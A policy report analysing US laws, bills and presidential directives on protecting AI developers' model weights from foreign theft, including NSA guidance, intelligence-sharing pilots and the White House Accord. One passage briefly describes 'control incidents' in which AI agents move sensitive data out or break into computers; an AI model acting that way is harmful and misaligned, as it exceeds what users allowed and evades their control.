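The strategies need to cover only cyber threats, which may not include an employee recruited by a foreign service. Section 6601 doesn't mention staff, vetting or counterintelligence, all of which were in S. 3202. The NSA could still discuss insiders among the security challenges it identifies, but the law doesn't require it to. That is a considerable gap, given that the clearest court case of stolen AI secrets concerns a Google engineer.

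While developing the guidance, the Director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with other agencies, researchers and companies on the safety and security of AI models, and may provide computing resources for this. The law does not require the NSA or anyone else to take part.

The voluntary clause has some merit. The NSA had already begun working with selected AI firms in 2024 without any legal duty to do so, and companies may speak more openly to an agency if they are free to stop working with it. But guidance on protecting a training cluster is likely to be poor if its writers haven't seen how a developer runs one. H.R. 3919 and S. 3202 would have required the NSA to at least try to learn how developers run them.

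The Director "shall publish" the guidance and "may update" it. Publishing here means sharing it with agencies, researchers and companies "as determined appropriate by the Director, at unclassified or classified levels". The NSA could probably comply by giving a classified document to three large developers.

Classifying the advice would let the NSA describe specific weaknesses without revealing them to attackers. But it would exclude most of the people who need the advice, because few employees of a start-up or a data-labelling vendor hold security clearances. The usual solution is a public document with a secret annex. Both bills provided for this, whereas section 6601 lets the Director choose.

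### What Congress left out

The table compares the two bills with the law.

| | H.R. 3919 (House bill) | S. 3202 (Senate bill) | Section 6601 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which technology | Advanced AI that the Director thinks would gravely threaten national security if stolen | The same, plus the AI supply chain | "Advanced" AI technologies, with no definition, and their supply chain |
| Which attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | States and other highly resourced actors | "Nation-state adversaries" |
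| Theft or sabotage | Theft | Both | Both, though the Center's new function mentions only theft |
| Deadlines | 90 and 270 days after enactment, for reports | 180 and 365 days after enactment, for reports | None |
| Reports to Congress | A progress report and a final report | A progress report and a final report | None |
| Required contact with developers | Yes | Yes | No, voluntary |
| Public version | Required | Required | Not required |

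The deadlines in the bills applied only to reports on the guidance, but the NSA could hardly have sent Congress a final report, with a public version, before writing the guidance. If Congress had kept the House timetable and counted from 18 December 2025, the first report would have been due on 18 March 2026 and the final one on 14 September. Under the Senate timetable, they would have been due on 16 June and 18 December. Because section 6601 sets no date, it is hard to show that the NSA is late, which makes the duty harder to enforce.

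The missing definitions affect distillation in particular. Both bills defined technology theft to include the "exploitation of public interfaces", which arguably covers a Chinese company that distils an American model by sending it millions of requests. Such a company could also count as a highly resourced actor, whether or not its government was involved. Section 6601 uses the phrase "technology theft" without defining it and names only nation-state adversaries. The NSA can treat distillation as theft by a state, but the law doesn't clearly require guidance on it.

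The bills also gave the Director a test for which AI systems to focus on. Examples included systems that match or exceed human experts in cyberattacks, in chemical, biological or nuclear matters, or in research and self-improvement. That test would have clearly directed the NSA's attention to frontier developers. Under section 6601, "advanced" could mean only those developers' models or a much wider range of products. Guidance written for everyone might be too general to help the few companies whose model weights matter most.

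There are some decent arguments for the shorter text. Ninety days is a short time for an agency to survey a fast-changing industry, and a tight deadline might have produced a generic document that developers ignored. Section 6601 also makes guidance a continuing function of the Center and expressly allows updates, while the two bills called for a single piece of work ending in a final report. But these are reasons to set a later deadline or require regular reports, rather than to omit both. Companies and the public can't ask the NSA for a briefing whenever they like, as the intelligence committees can.

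### Has the NSA published the guidance?

As of 8 December 2026, almost a year after section 6601 became law, the NSA does not appear to have publicly released the required guidance. It may have finished a classified version and shared it with some companies, which the law allows and outsiders might not hear about. The agency has issued other advice on AI security, which is easy to confuse with the required guidance.

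The closest match is the September advisory on distillation, which the NSA, CISA and FBI addressed to American AI companies. But it covers only one technique, while guidance under section 6601 must cover recovery after an attack and a much wider set of vulnerabilities, including those in the supply chain.

On 20 October the renamed Super Intelligence Security Center joined CAISSI, CISA and others in releasing ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. The NSA (2026) defines these "control incidents" as cases in which AI agents take significant actions the user did not intend, such as moving sensitive data to an outside system or breaking into a computer. The guidance addresses accidents with AI rather than theft by foreign states, although some of the same precautions would help against spies. For example, a developer that records and limits outgoing data can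 catch a human thief as well as a misbehaving agent.

The NSA had already published advice on deploying AI systems securely and, in a joint document with the FBI, CISA and foreign partners, on protecting the data used to train and run them. FedScoop mentioned both in November 2025, so they predate section 6601. The NSA could reuse parts of them, but the deployment advice is mostly for organisations that use AI, which may never hold the weights of the models they pay for.

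The best evidence that the NSA is doing more than publishing comes from a statement to the news site Axios. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was working with developers against foreign intelligence services, which the NSA said "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The NSA's list of targets includes people, whom section 6601 doesn't mention.

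The NSA had reason to describe the relationship warmly. Axios had just reported that the agency was alarmed by AI discoveries about breaking encryption and feared that China would steal the work, and the NSA wanted to deny that it was slowing the technology down. In the published parts of its statement, the agency doesn't explain what its help consists of or identify any guidance. Such collaboration is consistent with both the voluntary clause of section 6601 and what the agency was doing with selected firms before the law existed, so outsiders can't tell whether the mandate has changed anything.

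### What the Senate's 2027 bill would add

The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) voted 14 to 3 in May 2026 to approve its next yearly bill, S. 4615, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 704 would revive the test-bed from the 2024 draft, in nearly the same words. The Center would have to offer it to academic and private researchers at a subsidised price for research on AI security. Other federal agencies could also use it but would have to cover the cost.

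The main addition since 2024 is pre-release testing, in which researchers could examine a vendor's private model in a secure environment with the vendor's consent. They could publish their findings, except where the Director needed to protect classified information or the vendor's secrets.

In return, companies would get guidance based on the tests. The Director "shall share" it so that vendors could choose to fix security problems in their models. It could also help them stop foreign governments from using the models for hacking, weapons development or surveillance. This duty would be stronger in one way than the one in section 6601, because the advice would come from experiments on real frontier models and the NSA would have to pass it on. But it would depend on companies volunteering their models, and they could ignore the advice.

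If a researcher in the test-bed found that a certain sequence of questions makes an unreleased model reveal its hidden reasoning, the developer could fix this before release and make the model harder to distil. This research would do little to stop a hacker from copying the weights off the developer's servers, since the test-bed would examine the model and not the building, staff or network around it. The test-bed could add some risk if the developer had to place a second copy of the weights there. Section 704 calls for secure access but doesn't specify where the weights would be.

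Section 704 also has a drafting problem. It tells the Director to make the greatest practicable use of infrastructure provided under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The clause seems to be left over from the 2024 draft, written when the order was still in force.

A more awkward problem is the numbering. After section 6601, the Center's list of functions has four items:

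1. guidance against counter-AI techniques
2. secure adoption of AI
3. guidance against theft
4. other functions the Director considers appropriate

Section 704 would renumber item 3 as item 4 and insert the test-bed as the new item 3, as if the theft guidance had never been added. The list would then have two items numbered 4. The rules for the theft guidance would still refer to "subsection (c)(3)", so the requirement to publish guidance, read literally, would apply to the test-bed instead.

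This looks like a mistake rather than an attempt to repeal the duty, because the words about theft would all remain in the statute. A court or agency lawyer could probably work out what Congress meant, and negotiators could fix the faulty cross-reference by changing a few numbers. If they don't, it would be another flaw in a mandate that already lacks a deadline and a report to Congress.

Section 701 of S. 4615 would create a three-year pilot programme for sharing secret intelligence with AI companies that serve the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. Section 704 would not require the NSA to share such intelligence with developers.

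### The House's 2027 bill

House members introduced their own *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), H.R. 9624, on 9 July 2026. The House Intelligence Committee approved it in a closed session that month, as Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported. The committee says the bill would "codify and expand" the role of the AI Security Center and strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats and safety.

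"Codify" is slightly odd here, because section 6504 already put the Center into law in 2024. The committee may mean that it would write into statute some work the Center already does by choice. That could matter, because the Director can drop work that rests only on the catch-all function. It is unclear from the committee's summary whether the larger role would include helping private developers, as distinct from helping the government use AI safely.

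Most of the AI measures in the summary concern the agencies' own use of the technology. The bill would significantly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber work and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies. It also includes measures meant to improve American counterintelligence, which could benefit developers without the NSA's involvement.

### The compromise bill of December 2026

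On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated defence authorization bill for 2027. It drew on the version the committee had reported in June and the one the House had passed in July. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes the intelligence committees' Intelligence Authorization Act, again as Division F. This is the third year running that the defence bill has included their legislation.

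The compromise includes a Division F, but that doesn't establish that the test-bed, the sharing pilot or the House's larger role for the Center survived the negotiations. The section numbers 701 and 704 come from S. 4615 and shouldn't be cited as sections of the compromise. Intelligence provisions in the previous two defence acts had section numbers in the 6000s, and any that survive this year will probably have similar ones.

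The House copy of the compromise, dated 8 December, still had a blank where the bill number should go. Nothing in Division F binds the NSA until the compromise becomes law. The NSA's existing duty to publish guidance on theft, under Section 6601, doesn't depend on the compromise passing. Section 6601 has no expiry date, so the duty will remain unless Congress amends or repeals it.

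## What have presidents ordered without waiting for Congress?

In June 2026 President Trump gave four senior officials, including the Director of the NSA, 120 days to form partnerships with AI companies and help protect their technology. Section 6601 has no deadline and only allows the NSA to work with companies, so Trump asked for more than Congress had. But his order depends on powers and money that the agencies already have, and a later president could cancel it in a day.

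### What a president can order

The president heads the executive branch, so he can tell agencies how to use the powers they already hold. He usually does this through an executive order, which the government publishes, or a national security memorandum, which he can keep secret. Neither needs a vote in Congress, and officials have to follow both.

The president could have the NSA's AI Security Center start helping private developers without a new law. The 2024 law lets the NSA's Director add to the Center's functions, and the Director answers to the president.

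A 1990 presidential directive, National Security Directive 42, created the interagency committee for national security systems, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), and the committee still exists. But a developer's own training cluster normally isn't a national security system, and a president can't change the statute that defines one.

A president can order the NSA to warn a developer about a planned attack, even if the company has no government contract, because the agency already collects that kind of information and officials can decide to pass it on. The president can't order the NSA to put monitoring equipment on the company's network against its will unless an existing law allows it. The Supreme Court set this limit in 1952, after President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The court ruled that he needed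 authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither.

The president can't hire more analysts to protect AI developers by signing an order. Under the Constitution, only Congress can release money from the Treasury, so the NSA would have to take people off other work or wait for a larger budget.

A president can revoke his predecessor's orders. Trump revoked two of President Biden's orders on AI, according to the notes to the US Code on the website CustomsMobile. He revoked the first, Executive Order 14110, on the day he took office in January 2025. That July he revoked the second, an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed six days before leaving office.

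### The memorandum of June 2026

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. Most of it is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, but one paragraph, section 4(c), covers protecting the companies that build the technology.

It requires four officials to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure America's most advanced AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". They are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the NSA, who must act through the AI Security Center. The 120-day period ended on 3 October 2026.

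The partnerships "may include":

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support similar to what the military's suppliers get

The officials therefore have to form partnerships, but they can choose what the partnerships involve. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the memorandum as directing agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. This describes the aim fairly but overstates what the text requires. Briefing a few developers every three months would probably satisfy section 4(c), and companies can refuse help.

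Section 2(a) of the memorandum requires "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" to make the newest models available to national security staff. The government is the customer in these partnerships, which needn't make the developer any safer.

Still, the list in section 4(c) is a good one. It includes staff and data centres, which section 6601 leaves out, and it names distillation, which section 6601 may or may not cover. It also resembles Gekker and colleagues' list of what a developer would need to withstand a state's top-priority attack. They suggested starting with the Energy Department for secure sites, and the Energy Secretary is one of the four officials responsible.

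The last item on the list could matter most to smaller companies, because section 4(c) doesn't require the military ties that a company needs for the NSA's free security services. The largest developers may gain little from it. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Those companies probably qualify for the services already, while a start-up with no military customers probably doesn't. The NSA's lawyers would still have to find an existing legal power to treat such a start-up like a military supplier.

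Protecting data centres is difficult in practice because developers rent much of their computing from other companies. If a developer asked the NSA to inspect a cloud provider's site, the provider would also have to agree, and the memorandum doesn't give the agencies any power to compel it.

Section 4(c) also omits some agencies that a developer might expect to hear from. Trump addressed the memorandum to the FBI's Director and the Secretary of Homeland Security, among others, but the section doesn't require either of them to form partnerships. The FBI can still investigate a spy inside an AI company under its ordinary powers, though it has no deadline for building a relationship with the company beforehand.

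Two other parts of the memorandum could help developers indirectly. By 3 September, officials had to draw up a plan for giving national security agencies enough computing power, including high-security AI facilities. Building those facilities might teach the government how to protect a very large data centre from a capable state, though developers get no right to use them. The Director of National Intelligence must also give priority to collecting intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. An agency that studies a Chinese model closely may find signs that its makers copied an American one, but it could do this well and still neglect to watch for spies who are planning a theft.

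Section 4(c) does not require the officials to tell Congress or the public whether they met the October deadline. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which might contain more detailed instructions for protecting developers or might not mention developers at all.

### The 2024 memorandum that it replaced

Biden issued the first national security memorandum on AI, later known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. That day his economic adviser argued that keeping the American lead in the most advanced models would be vital to national security (Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*). According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, NSM-25 included measures to "strengthen and protect" the country's AI industry and research, and protections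 for privacy and civil rights in agencies' own use of AI.

NSM-25 committed the government to protecting the intellectual property and infrastructure of American AI companies from foreign intelligence services, and to helping the companies where necessary. White House staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days from the date of the memorandum to recommend changes to the intelligence agencies' priorities, so that the agencies would get better at spotting such threats. The Director's office had 180 days from the same date to identify, with other agencies, the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways a foreign power could disrupt or compromise them.

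Biden left office on 20 January 2025, two days before the first deadline and about three months before the second, so finishing the work depended largely on his successor. Trump left NSM-25 formally in force for more than sixteen months, then rescinded it and the guidance agencies had issued under it when he signed the new memorandum. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the work on foreign spies the agencies had completed by then.

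The White House said in its fact sheet that NSM-25 had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the military too dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint is about protecting developers, and Trump kept that aim. His version puts more weight than Biden's on working directly with companies and less on finding out what foreign spies are doing. Two presidents who disagreed about much of AI policy both wanted intelligence agencies to help developers, so a third might well keep some version of the idea. But because a president could replace the order, agencies may be reluctant to build a long programme on it, and companies may hesitate to give them access.

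### When developers lend their models to the government

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but most of its detailed instructions are about defending government systems and critical infrastructure rather than AI companies.

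The exception concerns models that developers choose to show the government early. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework for this. A developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The access would be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

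These requirements are useful because early access can create a security problem. If a developer handed over a copy of its model weights, a spy could try to steal them from a government computer instead of the company's. The risk would be smaller if officials used the model over a network while the weights stayed on the developer's servers, but someone could still leak what they learned about the model.

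It is hard to judge whether the requirements are strict enough. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework, which was still confidential. Attackers could study the details of security arrangements, which is some reason to keep them secret. But the government could publish the main terms, such as who is responsible if a model leaks, without revealing those details.

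### What the Accord and the task force add

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. As described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page document contains no promises about security against foreign spies.

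The companies agreed to have internal controls on their frontier models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The cybersecurity controls are meant to stop models from harming others, for example by breaking into systems they weren't supposed to enter. An auditor who looked only at these commitments could approve a company that guarded its own model weights poorly.

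The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices for AI safety. They could sensibly use those meetings to agree on protection against theft, but the dates they set in December were for other work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they will hire auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If the control standards include the security of model weights, the Accord would become more relevant to this report.

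Even then, nobody could enforce it in court. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that called it "nonbinding." According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The task force that agreed those December dates with the companies is the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office among the other members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its stated purpose, to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, could include stopping theft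 but doesn't mention it.

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted a charter in October. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

So far, the main link between the task force and developers' security is Clayton. As Director of National Intelligence, he is one of the four officials whom the June memorandum required to form partnerships. He now also meets the largest developers about the Accord and could easily use those meetings to ask what threats they see and what help they want, but there is no public evidence that he has done so.

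### The NSA's statement of December 2026

On 8 December, about two months after the memorandum's deadline, the NSA told Axios that it was helping developers defend their models, research and people, Lotz reported. The agency said it wanted to make sure the companies' technology "stays secure and can be developed at full speed with confidence".

The NSA's statement fits the June memorandum better than it fits section 6601. It mentions helping to protect people, which is close to the memorandum's offer of help with vetting staff, while section 6601 is about technology. It also describes the work as a collaboration, which the memorandum requires and section 6601 only permits. However, the parts of the statement that Axios published don't mention the memorandum, and some of the collaboration may predate Trump's order.

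The NSA also said it was advancing research that improves national security. The memorandum lists joint research, but research done for the government's benefit doesn't necessarily protect the company. The agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their work on encryption, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

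### Statute, directive or agreement

The table compares the three ways of arranging protection, using section 6601, the June memorandum and the Accord as examples.

| | Statute (section 6601) | Presidential directive (June memorandum) | Voluntary agreement (the Accord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end it? | Congress, by passing another law | The president or any successor | Any company can withdraw |
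| Is it public? | The text is, but the NSA may classify the guidance | The text is, but the annex is classified | The text is |
| Does it bring money? | No, though Congress can fund the work separately | No, agencies must use existing budgets | No, companies pay their own costs |
| Who can enforce it? | Mainly Congress, through hearings and budgets | The president, by instructing or dismissing officials | Nobody in court, though public and political pressure may help |

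The memorandum's final section rules out any right that a company could enforce against the government, so a developer that asked for a partnership and got no reply couldn't use the memorandum to sue.

A directive may work better than a statute while the president cares about the subject. He can telephone the NSA's Director and ask which companies the agency has helped, whereas a congressional committee may wait months for a hearing. A statute is most useful when the president loses interest or a new one takes office, because the agency still has the duty. Congress could get some of the advantages of each by writing section 4(c), with its deadline and list of services, into law and adding the money and reports that Trump's version lacks.

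## How would secret threat intelligence reach companies, and has it helped before?

Threat intelligence is the first item on the June memorandum's list of what agencies may offer developers. Sharing it is difficult because the NSA often has the strongest reasons to keep the most useful warnings secret. Intelligence agencies have some established ways around this problem, and the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill would have the NSA try them with AI companies for three years. Similar past programmes produced some useful warnings, but the best-known evaluation found that companies already had most of what the government sent them.

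### Why a good warning can be costly to give

An engineer can act on a warning only if it contains details, such as the internet address of the attacker's server, the fingerprint of a malicious file or the name of a stolen account. But those details may also reveal to the attacker how the NSA got them. If only four hackers know the address of a new server and a developer blocks it on the day they switch it on, they can guess that someone is reading their messages. They will then change their phones and passwords, and the NSA will lose its source.

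A vague warning such as "Foreign states are targeting AI companies" reveals no secrets, but it doesn't help a security team do anything it wasn't already doing.

This difficulty also arose in the Second World War, when the British knew the routes of many enemy supply convoys from decrypted messages. Before attacking a convoy, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to fly over it, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft and keep using the broken code.

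An intelligence officer deciding whether to warn a company also has an incentive to stay silent. The officer's colleagues will know and be angry if a warning exposes a source, but if the officer says nothing and a developer's model weights are stolen, probably nobody will connect the theft to that silence. This is a fairly good argument for a legal duty to share, since merely permitting officers to share does little to change their incentives. But sharing would still endanger sources, so any sensible duty has to let the agency withhold some information.

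The simplest remedy is to remove the source from the warning, which analysts call sanitising. They might write "a foreign service plans to use this server" without mentioning the intercepted call. They can also hide the server's address in a list of fifty others that private security companies have already published. Sanitising works badly when the detail is rare enough to reveal the source by itself, as in the example of the four hackers.

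A tear line makes sanitising faster. The analyst writes the full secret report above a marked line and, below it, a shorter version that officials can release to people with a lower clearance or none. The name comes from tearing off the bottom of a paper report. Because the analyst writes both versions at once, nobody has to begin a slow declassification review after a company asks for help.

The government can also give some of a company's staff security clearances so that they can read the classified parts of a report. Clearances require a background investigation, and the holder needs a secure place to read or discuss the material. Only US citizens can normally get one, which is a problem for AI developers because many of their engineers are foreign nationals. A cleared security chief may therefore learn what is wrong but be forbidden to explain it to the people who have to fix it.

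The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) favours faster clearances for leading AI vendors and researchers, or "one-time read-ins", which give someone access to particular secrets once. The committee thinks either would "dramatically enhance" the country's ability to identify and counter foreign threats involving American AI. A read-in suits an emergency but is less useful in a campaign that lasts months, when the same person may need weekly updates.

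Faster clearances for AI staff may well be worthwhile, but they'd be an exception to rules that the committee is trying to tighten. Elsewhere in the report, it asks for yearly figures, going back to 2017, on interim clearances and other approvals that depart from the usual investigative standards. It also shares the concern of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that the data on how long clearances take is unreliable, so it would be hard to tell how much time the faster clearances saved.

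### Following one warning

The following example is invented, but it shows where a warning can get stuck.

1. On Monday the NSA intercepts a message between two members of a foreign hacking group. They have stolen the login of a contractor who maintains servers for an American AI developer, and have rented a server in Europe to receive the developer's model weights.
2. On Tuesday an analyst writes a report. The secret part names the group and the intercepted phone. The part below the tear line gives only the server's address and advises AI developers to block it and check contractors' accounts.
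3. On Wednesday a reviewer asks how many people knew the address. The hackers rented the server through a public company and have used it against other victims, so several security firms could have found it. The reviewer approves the release.
4. On Thursday morning the NSA sends the releasable text to the developer's security team, and an officer briefs its cleared security chief on the rest.
5. An engineer searches the network logs, finds a contractor's account sending data to the address, cuts the connection and disables the account.
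6. On Friday the developer sends the NSA a copy of the hackers' software, which the agency can use to warn other companies.

The tear line gave the engineer enough to stop the theft without learning about the phone. The secret briefing also helped, because a security chief who knows a state is behind the intrusion will look for other ways in instead of assuming that closing one account has ended it.

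Whether the warning arrives in time depends partly on the developer's own defences. Say the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the developer limits outgoing data so that the hackers can copy only 100 gigabytes a day. If they begin on Tuesday morning and the warning arrives on Thursday morning, they'll have 200 gigabytes, a fifth of the model, which probably won't run. If the review takes an extra week, they'll have 900 gigabytes. Without the limit, they might have finished on Tuesday, and even a very quick agency would have been too late.

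The example also assumes favorable conditions for the NSA. The message named the victim, the hackers had used the server before, and the reviewer was quick. If the server had been new, the reviewer might have allowed only the security chief to see the address, or delayed the warning until there was another plausible explanation for how the developer had found out.

### What section 701 would set up

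Section 701 of S. 4615, the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill, would turn these methods into a programme for AI companies, if it survived the negotiations over the compromise defence bill.

The NSA's Director would have 180 days after the bill became law to set up a three-year pilot programme through the AI Security Center. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the pilot would have to begin by late June 2027 and could last until the middle of 2030.

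The bill divides the threat information to be shared into five kinds:

- foreign adversaries' use of American AI for propaganda, hacking, weapons or surveillance
- threats from those countries, including signs that someone has broken into a company's network, an AI system or its supply chain
- secret or fraudulent access to a company's systems in order to take its technology, including by extracting a model's abilities
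- sabotage of AI systems or their supply chain
- observations and concerns from vendors and researchers about any such activity

The third kind clearly covers distillation, unlike section 6601. The second and fourth cover training data, software libraries and the computers that train and run models, so the NSA could warn a developer about poisoned data as well as stolen weights. The list doesn't mention recruited employees, but the pilot would share "intelligence" as well as threat information. Intelligence legally includes counterintelligence, so the NSA could probably warn a company about a spy on its staff.

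The information could pass between an intelligence agency and a single company, among several companies in a group, or through another mechanism that the Director runs or oversees. One-to-one exchanges suit warnings about a particular victim, and a company may speak more frankly about a break-in when its competitors aren't in the room. Group exchanges suit distillation, because the Chinese companies spread their requests across several providers.

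The Director would have to write procedures for making intelligence usable without exposing how the agency got it. The bill's examples include tear lines, separable summaries, classified annexes and industry staff with security clearances. The bill doesn't set a time limit, although a day's delay can make a warning useless.

Under section 701, the NSA Director "shall" establish the pilot but "may" authorise the sharing, so sharing intelligence is optional. The pilot's stated purpose is to assess whether sharing is feasible and advisable. A Director who shared very little could therefore argue that the agency had complied, and a developer that didn't get a warning would have no obvious breach to point to.

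### What companies could do with the intelligence

Companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or mitigate malicious foreign activity that exploits access to American AI systems and the infrastructure behind them. A developer that learned a reseller was a front for a Chinese competitor could close the reseller's accounts. But it couldn't use the intelligence to win customers from a rival that had dealt with the same reseller, and it would need the NSA's permission to cite the intelligence in a public lawsuit.

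A company also couldn't share the intelligence with anyone except an intelligence agency or another company that qualifies for the pilot, unless the Director expressly allowed it. This rule protects sources, but it could make the problem harder to fix. In the example above, the stolen login belonged to an outside contractor. The developer could disable the account, but it might not be able to tell the contractor why, and the hackers could still be inside the contractor's network. The developer also couldn't forward the warning to CISA, which isn't an intelligence agency.

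Because the restriction isn't limited to classified material, a strict reading could cover the text below the tear line, which the NSA writes for a wider audience. The restriction mentions only "intelligence", which the bill uses as a separate term from "threat information", so a server address alone might not be covered. The NSA could avoid the uncertainty by stating in each warning who else may see it.

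The bill bars the Director from choosing participants in a way that gives one qualifying company an advantage over another in the market or in government purchasing. A developer that could tell customers it receives secret NSA warnings might win contracts from one that couldn't, even if its security were no better. For the same reason, the bill says that joining isn't a government endorsement. It also bars the Director from excluding a company for its political views.

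The rule on competitors applies to choosing participants, and is less clear about individual warnings. If the NSA learned of a plan to steal from one developer, it would naturally warn that developer first, even though this would help that developer more than its rivals. It would be unreasonable to make the agency wait until it had something equally useful for everyone. A fair test might be whether the NSA would have warned any other participant in the same position, but the bill leaves this to the Director.

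The Director must also set criteria for taking part. These may include a company's importance to national security, its ability to protect secrets, the maturity of its cybersecurity, and whether it has cleared staff or is willing to have more. The criteria are reasonable for classified material, since an agency shouldn't give secrets to a company that hackers have already penetrated. But they favour companies with good security, and those with poor security may need the warnings more. The NSA could deal with this by giving those companies only the text below the tear line, which the bill would allow but not require.

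Separate clauses deal with privacy, keep companies' submissions out of public-records requests, and stop the pilot from setting standards for AI development.

### Which developers would qualify?

In its report, the Senate Intelligence Committee describes section 701 as a way to share intelligence with "frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers". The bill's text describes a different group. A company has to be a "covered person", which has three parts:

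- The person must be a US citizen from outside the federal government.
- The person must develop, deploy or operate AI models or "critical enabling infrastructure".
- The person must provide those services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department.

The first part is odd, because companies aren't citizens in the ordinary sense. American law treats them as citizens for some purposes, such as deciding which court can hear a case, but intelligence statutes usually use the term "United States person", which includes companies incorporated in the country. The drafters almost certainly meant to include companies, since the bill also refers to a covered person's "employees or representatives". They could remove the doubt by using "United States person" instead.

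Even then, it would be unclear how the citizenship test applies to a developer with foreign owners or a laboratory abroad. An American company might run its most important research team in London through a British subsidiary. The parent could qualify to receive a warning but might not be allowed to pass it to the subsidiary.

The third part of the definition matters more in practice. Most of the largest developers already sell to the Defense Department, but the definition would exclude a start-up with an equally valuable training method and no sales to the department. It would also exclude a developer that refused military work on principle or lost its contracts in a dispute with the department, even though a foreign spy would have just as much reason to steal from it.

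The definition is also too broad. The bill defines an AI model as anything that can generate predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives without human input. A small contractor that runs a program to forecast demand for spare parts could therefore be a covered person. The Director could use the national security relevance criterion to put frontier developers first, but couldn't use it to admit a developer that doesn't meet the definition.

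A company that provides its model through another company is a borderline case. If the Defense Department rents a cloud service that includes a start-up's model, the cloud company clearly provides a service to the department, but the start-up may not. It is also unclear whether a developer's own suppliers would qualify. The data-labelling vendors whose contractors accessed Anthropic's Mythos Preview probably would not, unless they separately worked for the government.

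One reason to start with companies that serve the government is that they are more likely to have cleared staff and secure rooms. Another is that the Defense Department already has contracts with them that include security rules. Three years is a reasonable length for a trial with a small group. But if the aim is to protect the most valuable AI technology, a better test would be whether its theft would seriously harm national security. The earlier bills for an AI Security Playbook used a similar test.

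The committee seems to have noticed part of this gap. In its report, it separately directs the FBI's counterintelligence division and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, an office under the Director of National Intelligence, to set up threat briefings and two-way exchanges for AI vendors. The vendors could include model developers, infrastructure providers and academic or non-profit researchers, and the committee doesn't limit this to vendors that work for the government. The committee says it has "repeatedly heard" that the government isn't doing enough to engage leading AI companies on counterintelligence risks.

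This arrangement would reach more companies than section 701 and would probably be better suited to cases like that of Leon Ding, the former Google engineer. But it appears only in the committee's report, which doesn't bind agencies the way a statute does. Agencies usually take such directions seriously, though, because the committee helps decide their budgets and powers.

### The 2015 sharing act

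Developers already have a civilian way to exchange threat information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical signs of an attack, called cyber threat indicators, with each other and with the government. An indicator might be a malicious address, a description of a software flaw or the method an attacker used to get past a password check.

Sharing is voluntary under the act, which mainly removes companies' legal reasons not to share. Without it, a developer's lawyers might worry that a customer would sue over the disclosure of network data, or that regular meetings with rivals would look like collusion. The act protects companies from such lawsuits and from antitrust law if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. It also exempts shared indicators from public-records requests.

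The act also requires the Director of National Intelligence and several departments to have procedures for giving classified indicators to companies with suitable clearances, and for declassifying others so that more companies can use them. The government has therefore had a general duty to organise this kind of sharing for more than a decade. Section 701 would add a specific agency, industry and timetable.

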